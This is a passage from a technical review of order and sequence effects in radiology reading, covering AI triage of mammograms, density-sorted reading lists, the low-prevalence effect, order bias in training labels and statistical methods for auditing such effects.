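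Screening software also produces many false alarms even when it works as intended. In the Norwegian data that Larsen and colleagues analysed, Transpara's top score produced about 15 false alarms for every cancer. A reader who treats each false alarm as a fault could come to distrust a top score, even though women with cancer get that score much more often than women without cancer.

### Whether an independent first reading removes the bias

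Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer workflow may require readers to interpret the image without software first and record their impression. The advice can't influence that first reading, and the record later shows which decisions the advice changed. The veterinary radiologists who answered first showed a smaller jump at the flag threshold, which supports this idea.

But readers can still make a mistake when they revise their first opinion. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, readers made a biased decision in 33.9% of cases when wrong advice came after their own first reading and in 36.1% when it came before, a difference of four decisions out of 180. The 33.9% counts only correct impressions that readers changed, while the 36.1% may include mistakes they would have made without advice. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that the first reading protected readers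 much.

The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, hardly revised anything. The size of the change required may explain some of the difference. Pesapane and colleagues' altered recommendations were one category away from the original, while a veterinary radiologist had to reverse a yes-or-no answer. The veterinary radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider for each X-ray. This explanation is conjecture, since the studies also differed in their readers, images and software.

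Readers who revise less often aren't necessarily more accurate. If the reader and the software make independent mistakes, and the reader can't tell which is right when they disagree, switching to the software's answer helps only if the software is more accurate. Suppose the reader is right about 86% of cases and the software about 70%. In 1,000 cases, the reader will be right and the software wrong in about 258, and the reverse will be true in about 98, so the reader should keep the first opinion. If the software is right about 94% of cases, the numbers are about 52 and 132, and the reader should switch. Reluctance to revise would have protected the readers in Pesapane and colleagues' study from altered advice, but it probably left the veterinary radiologists with fewer correct answers.

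An unaided first reading also doesn't remove the influence of earlier patients. Serial dependence and changes in the recall threshold can affect the first opinion, and the software's track record can affect how readily the reader revises it. Earlier advice might also affect the first opinion. If the software has just marked tiny calcium deposits in three women, the reader may look harder for them in the fourth before seeing the advice about her. A reader who knows that advice is coming may also search less carefully. The experiments with a separate first reading didn't test either possibility. Doing so would require comparing first opinions of the same image after different advice about earlier patients.

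## Reading lists set by software and labels given in sequence

Software can affect a reader's judgment without giving any advice about the patient on the screen. Sorting the reading list or removing cases from it changes which images follow one another and how common disease is among them. Order effects could also pass from people to software, because many classifiers learn from labels that people gave to images one after another.

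### Mammograms sorted by density

If adaptation helps readers notice what is unusual, they might do better when each mammogram resembles the one before. Gommers and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study. Thirteen Dutch screening radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms, half with cancer, in three sessions at least two weeks apart. One session used a random order, another went from the least dense breasts to the densest, as measured by software, and the third used an order chosen by a neural network. Each radiologist did the three sessions in a random sequence.

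The network had learned from 43,443 screening examinations without any diagnoses. It learned to turn image patches from the same woman into similar lists of 2,048 numbers, even when the patches were rotated or blurred, and patches from different women into different lists. The researchers started with the examination that had the most extreme numbers, then repeatedly picked the remaining examination whose numbers were closest to those of the one just picked.

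| | Random order | Rising density | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.93 (p = 0.009) | 0.92 (p = 0.70) |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 81% (p = 0.78) | 80% (p = 0.79) |
| Specificity | 86% | 89% (p = 0.04) | 84% (p = 0.37) |
| Median reading time | 27.9 seconds | 24.3 seconds (p < 0.001) | 28.4 seconds (p = 0.02) |

The p-values compare each sorted order with the random one. Because there were two comparisons, the researchers required p < 0.025, so the rise in specificity was not significant. The result is borderline, though. The same difference had a p-value of 0.024, just under that threshold, in an earlier congress poster on 13 readers (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024). *Ordering mammograms for improved mammography screening performance*, a conference paper with ten readers, also has slightly different figures throughout.

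The gain in AUC was small, but 12 of the 13 radiologists improved. The time saving was less consistent. Based on the individual medians in Gommers and colleagues' supplementary tables, eight radiologists were faster with the density order and five were slower. The very low p-value comes from a comparison across the 150 examinations. A simple paired test across the 13 radiologists gives a p-value of about 0.2, so it is uncertain whether other radiologists would save time.

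### Why density order may have helped

The researchers attribute this to adaptation, since density changed only gradually along the list. The eye-tracking data suggest that the gradual change helped the radiologists more with judging lesions than with finding them. They first looked at the cancers after about one second in both orders, but then spent less time on them when the list was ordered by density (3.7 seconds against 4.6).

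Readers also rated breasts as denser when density rose along the list. This fits the laboratory finding that tissue looks denser after exposure to fatty tissue. The sorting seemed to improve cancer detection, but it also introduced an order effect into the density ratings.

The gain might instead come from starting with easier cases. The researchers put the least dense breasts first partly because these are easier to read, and they did not test the reverse order. A list that runs from dense to fatty should help about as much if adaptation explains the gain, but not if the easy start does.

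The learned order may have failed because it grouped the cancers together. Its list opened with 22 cancers in a row, and its runs of cancers or of healthy women averaged 6.0 examinations, compared with 2.3 in the random order. Gommers and colleagues suggest that this clustering made the radiologists uncertain and slowed them down. If so, the experiment was not a fair test of the method, because 150 ordinary screening examinations would include only one or two cancers. The network may also measure similarity by features other than those to which human vision adapts. Another possible reason is that picking the nearest remaining examination each time tends to leave unusual ones until last, where each can differ sharply from its neighbour.

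Sorting by similarity may have a drawback that the study did not measure. It puts similar images next to each other, where serial dependence is strongest. The AUC reflects only the net effect of any benefit from adaptation and any harm from serial dependence.

According to Radboudumc's *Study suggests reordering mammograms may improve breast cancer detection* (2024), Dutch radiologists normally read mammograms in the order they were taken. Sorting them by density instead would be easy, since software can already measure density. But the radiologists in the study had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and half the women had cancer. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density*, Lars Grimm called the results a rare opportunity but said the method needs significant further testing.

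### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Part of the cause is that readers need stronger evidence before they report a target, and they may also stop searching sooner. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the effect can occur even though a mammogram, unlike a brief signal on a radar screen, stays visible until the reader moves on.

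*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names, to the normal workflow of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where the prevalence was 50%.

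| | Normal workflow, about 1% cancer | Test session, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was significant, but the difference in false alarms wasn't. In the test session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the normal workflow, so those seven were visible enough to find.

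A higher threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. By a rough calculation from signal detection theory, a threshold change large enough to cause the extra missed cancers would also have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%. The actual rate was 20%, which suggests that readers also distinguished cancers from healthy tissue less well in the clinic. This is weak evidence, because there were only 50 cases of each kind. Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have reduced misses in the clinic, because readers would have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

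Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared readers given a list of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, with the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. The original radiologists had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The study readers, who did not know the proportion of cancers, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. The researchers think the study readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold.

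A lower threshold would explain the higher sensitivity but little of the lost specificity. By the same kind of calculation, it should have lowered specificity only to about 94%. The study readers were different people from the original radiologists and could not see the earlier images, biopsy history and reported symptoms that the original radiologists had. This missing information could explain much of the remaining loss. When the study readers used software calibrated for ordinary screening, their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%, so the software's threshold partly offset the effect of the list.

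### How triage changes the list

In AI triage, software sorts examinations by suspicion before a person reads them. The Norwegian results from Larsen and colleagues show how much this sorting can change the prevalence of cancer in a reading list. Suppose a clinic puts the examinations with the software's top score on one list and all the others on a second. The last column gives the probability of cancer for a finding that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it.

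| List | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence | Probability of cancer with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 7% |
| Top score | 107 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 40% |
| All other scores | 893 | 1.4 | 0.15% | 1.5% |

A reader of the low-risk list would see a cancer about once in 16 batches of 40, compared with once in three batches without triage. Some change in the reader's threshold is reasonable, because the software's score gives information about each woman. But the last column assumes that the software's errors and the reader's are independent. If the software gave a low score because it detected the same faint density and classified it as harmless, a reader who discounts the density and also allows for the low prevalence counts part of the evidence twice.

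It is unclear how many more cancers the reader of the low-risk list would miss. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect sensitivity to fall on such lists, but they did not test one. Evans and colleagues compared 1% with 50%, which is weak evidence about the step from 0.8% to 0.15%. They considered the rise from 0.3% to 1% in their study too small to matter, and a fall of similar proportions might not matter much either.

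Even a large effect would involve few women. If the share of cancers missed on the low-risk list rose by 18 percentage points, the difference between Evans and colleagues' two settings, readers would miss about 0.25 more cancers per 1,000 people screened. A four-point fall in the share missed on the top-score list would offset this, because that list has nearly five times as many cancers. However, readers might recall more healthy women from the top-score list.

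Clinics can also remove low-risk examinations from the list, so that nobody reads them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a feasibility study from 2019, explored this and named low prevalence as one reason readers miss visible cancers. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a similar reason for sorting preventive chest X-rays, of which only 1% to 20% show disease. The remaining list has a higher prevalence, which should make readers more sensitive, but they cannot find cancers in the examinations that the software removed.

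A third arrangement keeps all examinations on one list but puts the most suspicious first. Overall prevalence stays the same, but cancer is common at the start and almost absent at the end. The reader might carry a low threshold from the first cases into the next ones and reach the last ones with a very high threshold. Backmann and colleagues suspected something similar in Norway, where staff seem to have moved suspicious cases forward by hand. Suspicious lesions would also follow one another far more often than on an ordinary list, creating conditions that favor serial dependence and that screening mostly lacks.

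### Trials of AI triage

The largest effects in triage studies are on workload. In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, radiologists did not read examinations that software classified as low risk, which cut their workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost 15%, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

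The higher prevalence of cancer on the shortened list may have made radiologists more willing to recall. But a lower threshold alone would normally reduce the share of recalls that are correct, because the added recalls are less likely to be cancer than the existing ones. That share did not fall, which suggests that something else helped, likely the radiologists' access to the software's decision support. The trial compared the whole strategy with ordinary reading, so its results cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of the advice.

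The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports higher sensitivity with AI support and a comparable number of interval cancers. These results are reassuring about the workflow as a whole, but they don't show whether list order or prevalence changed how anyone read a particular mammogram.

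Simulations that reuse old readings cannot show how radiologists' decisions change when software shortens their reading lists. In a French study described in Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, researchers ran software on 55,589 existing mammograms and compared its output with the radiologists' recorded decisions. The software classified 76.6% of the examinations as low risk. The radiologists had read the full lists, and they might have decided differently if those low-risk examinations had been removed.

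Moving a patient to the front of the reading list shortens that patient's wait, even if the reader's decision stays the same, but makes other patients wait longer. If every reading takes the same time, the average wait doesn't change. Within a batch of 40 mammograms read at 30 seconds each, nobody can gain more than 20 minutes, which hardly matters in screening. The gain could matter much more where scans queue for hours or days. A shorter wait for patients with disease doesn't show that readers judge their images more accurately, and readers may judge the patients placed last less accurately. To measure an effect on judgment, researchers would have to place the same image at different points in the list, or on lists with different prevalence, and compare the decisions.

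### How pull enters a set of labels

People who label images for training a classifier also work through lists. Suppose that a labeller gives each image a score for how malignant it looks, and that the previous image pulls the score toward itself. Let *s*(*t*) be the true score of the image in position *t*, and *b* the strength of the pull. The label is

*y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *b*[*s*(*t* − 1) − *s*(*t*)],

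which is the same as (1 − *b*)*s*(*t*) + *bs*(*t* − 1).

If every labeller gets a separate random order, an image follows a different neighbour each time. On average, the neighbour's true score is the mean *m* of the other images. The image's average label is therefore

(1 − *b*)*s* + *bm*,

which lies closer to the mean than the true score does. The neighbours also add random error to individual labels. If *S* is the variance of the true scores, this error has a variance of *b*²*S* for one labeller and *b*²*S*/*n* for the average of *n* labellers, so it disappears as *n* grows.

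If all labellers share one order, the image always follows the same neighbour, whose true score is *s′*. The average label is then

(1 − *b*)*s* + *bs′*

however many labellers there are. Compared with separate orders, each image has an extra error of *b*(*s′* − *m*). Across images this error has a variance of *b*²*S*, which more labellers cannot reduce.

In a hypothetical set of images, the mean score is 20, the standard deviation is 30, and *b* is 0.13, roughly the pull that Manassi and colleagues measured between similar lesions. An image with a true score of 50 would get an average label of 46.1 if each labeller saw the images in a separate order. If the labellers shared an order, the average label would be 55.2 after an image that scores 90 and 43.5 after one that scores 0. With fifteen labellers, separate orders would reduce the typical neighbour error from 3.9 points to 1.0, while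 a shared order would leave it at 3.9.

Shrinkage toward the mean is a less serious problem than errors from a shared order. It keeps the images in their true ranking, so AUC doesn't change, and anyone who knows *b* and *m* can reverse it. Errors from a shared order can change the ranking. For example, an image with a true score of 55 gets a label of 47.9 if it follows an image that scores 0, while an image with a true score of 50 gets 55.2 if it follows one that scores 90.

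If adaptation outweighed serial dependence, *b* would be negative. Separate random orders would then exaggerate the differences between images, while a shared order would still leave errors specific to each image.

### Pull between similar images only

The simple formula leaves out that the pull is weaker between very different images. Suppose instead that *b* is 0.13 when two scores are within 25 points of each other and zero otherwise. The table compares the average labels under the two rules, with separate random orders, for a large set in which most images are clearly benign.

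| True score | Share of images | Average label, constant pull | Average label, similar images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 10% | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| 90 | 10% | 80.9 | 90.0 |

The labels now move toward whichever large group of images is nearby, rather than toward the overall mean. The clear cancers at 90 keep their scores because no other images in the set score close to them, while the doubtful images at 30 move further toward the benign group than under the simple formula. Dividing by 1 − *b* would not correct this. In a shared order, an image's label is wrong only if the image next to it in the order happens to be similar, so fewer labels are wrong, but the wrong ones are mostly near the crowded part of the scale.

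A single score is also a simplification here, because similarity in experiments with people depends largely on appearance, and two lesions can be equally suspicious without looking alike.

### Sequence effects in annotation

The best evidence on shared orders comes from text labels. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed data sets in which paid online workers had judged a series of items. In one data set, workers rated translations from 0 to 100. At least 15 workers rated each set of 100 sentence pairs, all in the same order. The researchers standardised each worker's ratings and compared translations that followed a highly rated one with translations that followed a poorly rated one.

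| Workers averaged | Gap in rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.12 |

Averaging 15 workers removed only a third of the gap, but the simple formula predicts no reduction at all. The part that disappeared may have come from workers' moods or drifting standards, which differ from person to person and so average out.

Mathur and colleagues also estimated how far each rating depended on the same worker's previous one, holding the translation's true quality constant. The coefficient was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks. However, they had no expert ratings for this data set and used the average of the workers' ratings as the true quality. That average includes any effect of the previous rating that the workers shared, so 0.03 is probably too low. Among reliable workers, the coefficient fell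 from 0.044 in the first third of the list to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

The direction of the effect depended on the task. When workers had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events came first, a "true" answer made the next "true" answer less likely. Workers may have expected the answers to alternate, or they may have judged each item by contrast with the previous one. A medical data set with yes-or-no labels could therefore have the opposite bias to one with graded scores.

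An item's position in the list can affect its rating independently of its neighbour. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers each scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two lowest items scored higher near the beginning than near the end, and the best item scored somewhat lower near the beginning. Workers seem to avoid extreme scores before they have seen the range of items. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that labels changed with the order of the items.

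Medical labelling is also affected by order. In the skin-lesion app data, the previous image influenced the labels people gave. Labels from screening reports could have the shared-order problem too, because the two readers in England normally go through a batch in the same order. Biopsy results avoid this problem, but only for women who have a biopsy, which depends on a reader's decision to recall them.

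### From biased labels to a biased model

The idea that a medical model would inherit these errors is an inference. None of these studies trained a medical model on order-biased labels, and no other published study seems to have done so. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) offers indirect support. Its models, which outline structures in images, learned severe biases that the researchers had deliberately put into the training outlines, but those biases were simulated and unrelated to order.

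The formula suggests which errors a model would learn. During training, the model gets the image and its label but not the image that the labeller saw before. If it learns to minimise the average squared error, its score for an image *x* approaches the average label of images like *x*:

(1 − *b*)*s* + *b* × (average true score of the images that came before images like *x*).

If the labelling order was random, that average is *m* for every kind of image, even if all the labellers used the same order. The model then learns the shrinkage, and the image-specific errors are noise that mostly averages out in a large training set. A shared random order would do more harm in a small training set, where the model may memorise individual labels, or in a test set, where wrong labels make correct answers count as mistakes.

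A systematic order is more dangerous. Suppose the labellers' list alternated between confirmed cancers and images from one hospital. Every image from that hospital would then follow a high score, which could raise its own label. If the hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable tint, the model could learn to give its patients higher scores. A stateless classifier trained this way would give each patient the same inflated score whatever the order of its inputs, so shuffling them would not reveal that the error began as an order effect in the labellers.

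## Tests that detect order effects

Shuffling can still reveal an order effect that arises while a classifier runs. But a single shuffle changes an image's position, its compute batch and what the program processed before it, so a useful audit changes one of these at a time.

### An audit for models

An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Restart the program and score each image alone.
2. Do exactly the same again several times, to measure random variation.
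3. Score each image in compute batches of different sizes. Then keep the batch size and the image's position constant and change the other images, for example from all normal to mostly cancers.
4. Restart the program, run a history such as 50 cancers or 50 normal images, and then score the image alone.
5. Run the whole list in several shuffled orders, with the settings the clinic uses.

If a score changes with the size of the batch but not with the content of the other images, rounding is the likely cause. If it changes with their content, the program probably normalises by the current batch or compares patients with one another. A change after step 4 means that the program has kept information from earlier images, either in a memory or in updated weights. Repeating the test after clearing only the memory shows which of the two is responsible. Higashi and colleagues made a similar comparison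 by running the same networks with their memory intact and with it set to zero. Step 5 is less specific, but it can detect effects outside the network, such as a brightness adjustment based on the day's images.

With a vision-language model, the auditor puts the history into the prompt as earlier cases and answers. If a program adapts during use, every test image changes it, so the auditor should save the program's state after each history and score each test image on a fresh copy of that state. The score from step 1 is a baseline and may not be the most accurate, since a classifier that uses statistics from the current batch does worst on single images.

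Step 2 is the same-order control from the Facet-Probe audit. Paruchuri and colleagues note that subtracting the control's flip rate estimates the order effect across the whole set but can't identify which individual flips the order caused.

The flip rate also rises with the number of runs. The model in the earlier example, which randomly gave a second answer in 5% of runs, would have a flip rate of 26% over six runs and 64% over twenty. The chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree is 9.5% in both cases, so it is a better measure for comparing audits with different numbers of runs.

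Auditors should compare scores as well as decisions. Earlier images might shift every score slightly, but a decision changes only if the score was close to the threshold, and a small test may include few such images. If none of 300 decisions changes, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

### Reversed decisions behind the same accuracy

As the speech classifier showed, overall accuracy can stay about the same even when many decisions change. Those changes can also affect one group of patients much more than another. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 images, 800 from an old scanner and 200 from a new one, in two different orders.

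| | Old scanner | New scanner | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 716 | 154 | 870 |
| Right only in the first order | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Right only in the second order | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Wrong in both orders | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Accuracy, first order | 90.3% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy, second order | 92.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Accuracy is 90% both times, but 60 patients get a different decision. Decisions change for 15% of patients scanned on the new scanner and fewer than 4% of those scanned on the old one, and accuracy on the new scanner falls by nine points. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for a change in paired accuracy, would detect no difference because 30 decisions became wrong and 30 became right.

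An audit should count the decisions that change when the order changes, and break them down by scanner, site and patient group. It should also count missed cancers and false alarms separately, since a different order could increase one and reduce the other while leaving accuracy unchanged.

### Regression on reading logs

Researchers can't restart a radiologist, but hospitals' logs record many thousands of decisions with their order and time. A regression can estimate whether each decision depends on the case before it. A simple version is

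log-odds of recall = *a* + *b* × (suspicion of previous image) + *c* × (previous decision) + *d* × (suspicion of current image) + controls.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Each reader has a separate baseline *a*, and the previous decision is coded as 1 for a recall and 0 otherwise. If there is no order effect, *b* and *c* are zero.

A test that leaves out each reader's baseline recall rate can find an order effect where none exists. Suppose one reader recalls 5% of women and another 15%, they read equally many cases, and order affects neither of them. In the pooled data, the recall rate is 12.5% for women who follow a recall and 9.7% for everyone else, because the second reader makes most of the recalls and so reads most of the cases that follow one. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012)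 examined over 170,000 cases at one English centre, where seven readers' recall rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.9%. Pooling equal numbers of cases from two readers at those extremes would produce a false difference of about 0.3 percentage points.

The controls should include time. In the same log, the recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten (p = 0.004). Neighbouring cases are read at similar distances from the last break, so recalls would cluster even if no case affected the next.

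The measure of how suspicious the current image looks must not itself depend on order. The other reader's decision is a poor choice in England, because both readers usually see the same case just before the current one. The score from a stateless classifier is safer, because it doesn't depend on earlier images. The eventual diagnosis is also safer, although a cancer that no reader recalls for further tests may not be found for years.

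Tests for order effects also need to account for clustering, where neighbouring cases resemble each other. According to ISRCTN's *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in Screening (CO-OPS) Trial* (2013), the trial's batches followed appointment order or its reverse, so neighbouring cases may share a site, a scanner or a type of clinic. *Does stimulus order affect central tendency and serial dependence* shows the problem in a task where people reproduced distances they had travelled. When successive distances were similar, a simple regression for one participant indicated repulsion from the previous distance, but adjusting for the other influences in the model revealed attraction. If neighbouring cases are similar, the previous case is correlated with the current one, and a regression that omits the current case attributes its effect to the previous one.

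Analysts should also decide in advance which effect to test. Alamudun and colleagues considered 17 factors from the current mammogram and the five before it. These factors can form more than 131,000 combinations. Some would reach p < 0.05 by chance if all were tested, and 100 mammograms per reader are far too few to test that many.

The CO-OPS batches that two readers read in opposite orders would allow a stronger comparison, because each woman has a different predecessor for each reader. Both readers see the same mammogram, so it can't explain a difference between their decisions. The readers disagreed about roughly 20,500 of these women. If each reader recalls 5% of cases, then in about 1,900 of the disagreements exactly one reader had recalled the preceding woman. If a preceding recall raised the chance of another from 5% to 6%, that reader would also be the one who recalled the current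 woman in about 55% of the 1,900, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A study of this size should detect that difference, but it would have to allow for readers who recall more women in general and for centres where the second reader could see the first decision.

### The future-image control

A regression can adjust only for clustering that someone has recorded. The future-image control helps detect the rest by repeating the regression with the next image in place of the previous one. An image that the reader hasn't opened yet cannot influence the current decision, so any association with it must come from clustering, changing standards or the analysis itself. Manassi and colleagues used this check in their lesion-matching task. They also subtracted each person's habitual errors for particular shapes, which made no significant difference to the result.

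Suppose the recall rate is 1.5 points higher after a suspicious image than after a normal one, and 1.0 point higher before a suspicious image than before a normal one. The best estimate of the order effect is the difference between the two, about 0.5 points. This assumes that clustering raises both figures equally, and that readers neither look ahead nor go back to change earlier decisions.

The control has to use the next image, not the reader's next decision. If one recall makes the next more likely, recalls will bunch together, and each decision will be associated with the following decision about as strongly as with the preceding one. Subtracting one association from the other would then remove a real order effect.

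The control can also expose a false effect that appears when a regression has a separate baseline for every batch. Suppose a reader recalls *k* of 40 women, in random positions. The chance of recall is then (*k* − 1)/39 for a woman who follows a recalled woman and *k*/39 for a woman who follows one who wasn't recalled. The difference is −1/39, or −2.6 points, even though there is no order effect. This bias almost disappears if the regression instead has one baseline per reader and each reader has thousands of cases. Researchers can also shuffle the cases within each batch many times and compare the real list with the shuffled ones, which have the same bias. But shuffling also breaks up any real clustering, so clustering can look like an order effect in this test.

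### Earlier images and earlier answers

A judgment may shift toward the previous answer and away from the previous image at the same time. Most answers are roughly correct, so the previous answer is usually close to the previous image. The two shifts then nearly cancel, and an analysis of either one alone may find nothing. For *The push–pull of serial dependence effects*, Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2023) collected 24,240 judgments from 16 people who reported the tilt of striped patches hidden in visual noise, and reanalysed four earlier data sets.

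The method relies on people's mistakes. If the previous patch was tilted slightly clockwise of the current one but the person reported it as slightly anticlockwise, attraction to the previous answer and repulsion from the previous patch would both push the current judgment anticlockwise, making the combined error easy to see. If the person had reported the previous patch correctly, the two effects would have pushed in opposite directions.

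The researchers fitted one model with the previous patch, one with the previous answer and one with both, then compared how well each predicted data not used for fitting. Only two of the five data sets had enough information to show both influences. In those two, judgments shifted toward the previous answer and away from the previous patch. Estimates from the model with both influences showed a shift toward the previous answer in all five data sets, but no reliable shift toward the previous patch in any of them.

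This challenges the description of serial dependence as a pull toward the previous image, at least for tilted lines, but it doesn't settle the question for lesions. In simulations under ideal conditions, Sadil and colleagues needed about 10,000 trials to reliably separate the influence of the previous image from that of the previous answer. With 5,000 trials, they succeeded only about three-quarters of the time. The thirteen radiologists who matched simulated lesions completed about 3,300 trials between them, so their data probably can't show whether the previous lesion or the previous answer caused the pull.

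An individual's result can also depend heavily on the choice of analysis. Zhang and Alais (2020), in *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences*, tested 29 people separately by shuffling each person's trials 10,000 times. Ten people showed attraction to their previous choice, seven showed repulsion from it and twelve showed neither. Only two of the 29 showed a significant effect of the previous stimulus.

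In a reading log, the cases that follow a mistake are the most informative. False recalls are common enough, but missed cancers are rare. At the Norwegian rate of about two missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, only about 156 of 78,000 readings would come right after one. A software score for the previous image gives the regression more information, because it also distinguishes doubtful images from plainly normal ones.

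### Effects that seem to reach two cases back

Correlated answers can make an effect appear to last longer than it does. Suppose each answer moves 30% of the way toward the previous answer, and nothing else carries over. An image that raises its own answer by 10 points raises the next answer by 3 and the one after that by 0.9. The image two cases back affects the current answer only through the answers before it, even though it seems to have a direct effect.

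Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026), in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, measured the problem with simulated experiments of 1,000 trials. When only the immediately preceding answer had a direct effect, the usual analysis still found a significant effect of the stimulus two trials back in up to 65% of experiments, depending on how strong and broad that direct effect was, instead of the expected 5% or so. The rate still reached 25% when only the preceding stimulus had an effect, so the analysis has other problems as well.

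In their correction, the analyst first fits the effect of the previous answer and subtracts it from the current error, then tests whether the earlier stimulus explains what remains. This cut false positives to 6–8%. In simulations with a real effect from two trials back, the corrected estimate was usually right.

They then applied the correction to data from four people in a 2014 experiment by Fischer and Whitney. The pull from two trials back fell from 0.90 degrees to 0.42, with an interval from −1.11 to 1.96. The corrected data no longer show the effect, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. In the larger of the human data sets that Higashi and colleagues compared with their networks, the same correction reduced this pull from 3.81 degrees to 2.12, which was still significant.

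Manassi and colleagues' study of radiologists predates this correction. Its evidence that the lesion two back pulls the current judgment toward it was already mixed, and some of that pull may have come through the radiologist's answer to the lesion in between. The effect of the immediately preceding lesion doesn't have this problem.

### How many readings an audit needs

Suppose readers recall 10% of women, and researchers want to detect a difference of one percentage point between women who follow a recall and women who don't. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The approximate number of independent readings is

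*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*) × *δ*²],

where *p* is the recall rate, *q* is the share of cases that follow a recall, and *δ* is the difference. Since readers recall 10% of cases, about 10% of cases follow a recall. The terms in *p* and *q* cancel, which leaves

*n* = 7.84 / 0.01², or about 78,000.

The total is so large because only about 7,800 of these readings follow a recall. If researchers could arrange for half the cases to follow a recall, they would need about 28,000 readings. Detecting a difference of half a point on an ordinary list would require about 314,000 readings.

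Most published data sets with detailed sequence analysis are much smaller. In *The Gambler's Fallacy in Screening Mammography*, Callen, Lobach and colleagues (2019) tested whether radiologists tend to expect a run of similar cases to end, which would be the opposite of a pull. Walter, in *Researchers examine how the gambler's fallacy impacts radiologists*, reports that they reviewed more than 8,500 consecutive examinations from one institution and found no effect of the preceding assessments. By the formula above, with a 10% recall rate, a data set of that size has 80% power only for a difference of about three percentage points. The study makes a large effect unlikely at that institution, but it does not rule out a one-point effect in either direction.

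The figure of 78,000 also assumes that the readings are independent, but readings by one person are not. Separate baselines deal with readers who recall more women than others. They don't deal with readers whom the previous case affects differently. If the average effect is one point and its standard deviation between readers is also one point, the required numbers are roughly these:

| Readers | Total readings needed |
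|---|---|
| 100 | 85,000 |
| 30 | 106,000 |
| 10 | 360,000 |
| 7 | No number is enough |

With seven readers, the average depends so much on which seven took part that adding cases can't make up for it. The table applies if researchers want to generalise to other readers. A centre that only wants to know about its own seven doesn't need to allow for differences between these readers and others. Either way, the analysis should account for the similarity between readings from the same session.

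### Random order, counterbalancing and washout

Reader studies can control order in advance by giving each reader a separate random order. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* analysed four sets of experimental data in which time per case fell by between 9% and 23% over the session. If every reader has the same order, the same cases always come last and get less time. Separate random orders spread this disadvantage over all the cases and vary the images shown before and after each one.

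As with image labels, the influence of neighbouring images then averages out over many readers, but it still affects each reading. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* describes a test set of 200 mammograms in random order, 20 of them with cancer. In such a list, a particular doubtful image would follow a cancer only about one time in ten. To measure the influence of a preceding cancer, researchers would do better to place the doubtful image after a cancer for half the readers and after a normal mammogram for the rest, then swap the arrangements in a later session.

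Counterbalancing controls for the order of conditions, such as reading with and without software, by having half the readers start with one condition and half with the other. Suppose accuracy is 80% without software, the software adds 5 points, and practice adds 3 points in the second session. Readers who start without the software will score 8 points higher with it, readers who start with it will score 2 points higher with it, and the average of the two differences is the software's 5-point effect.

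| | Without software | With software | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software first | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| With software first | 83% | 85% | 2 points |
| Average | 81.5% | 86.5% | 5 points |

The average is correct because practice helps each condition equally. If all the readers had started without software, the measured benefit would have been 8 points.

Counterbalancing fails if one condition affects later reading more than the other does. For example, the software might also teach readers to notice subtle signs, adding 2 points to their later unaided reading. The apparent benefit in the group that used the software first would then fall from 2 points to zero, and the average across the two groups would fall from 5 points to 4. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this error but requires more readers, because each reader is no longer compared with themselves.

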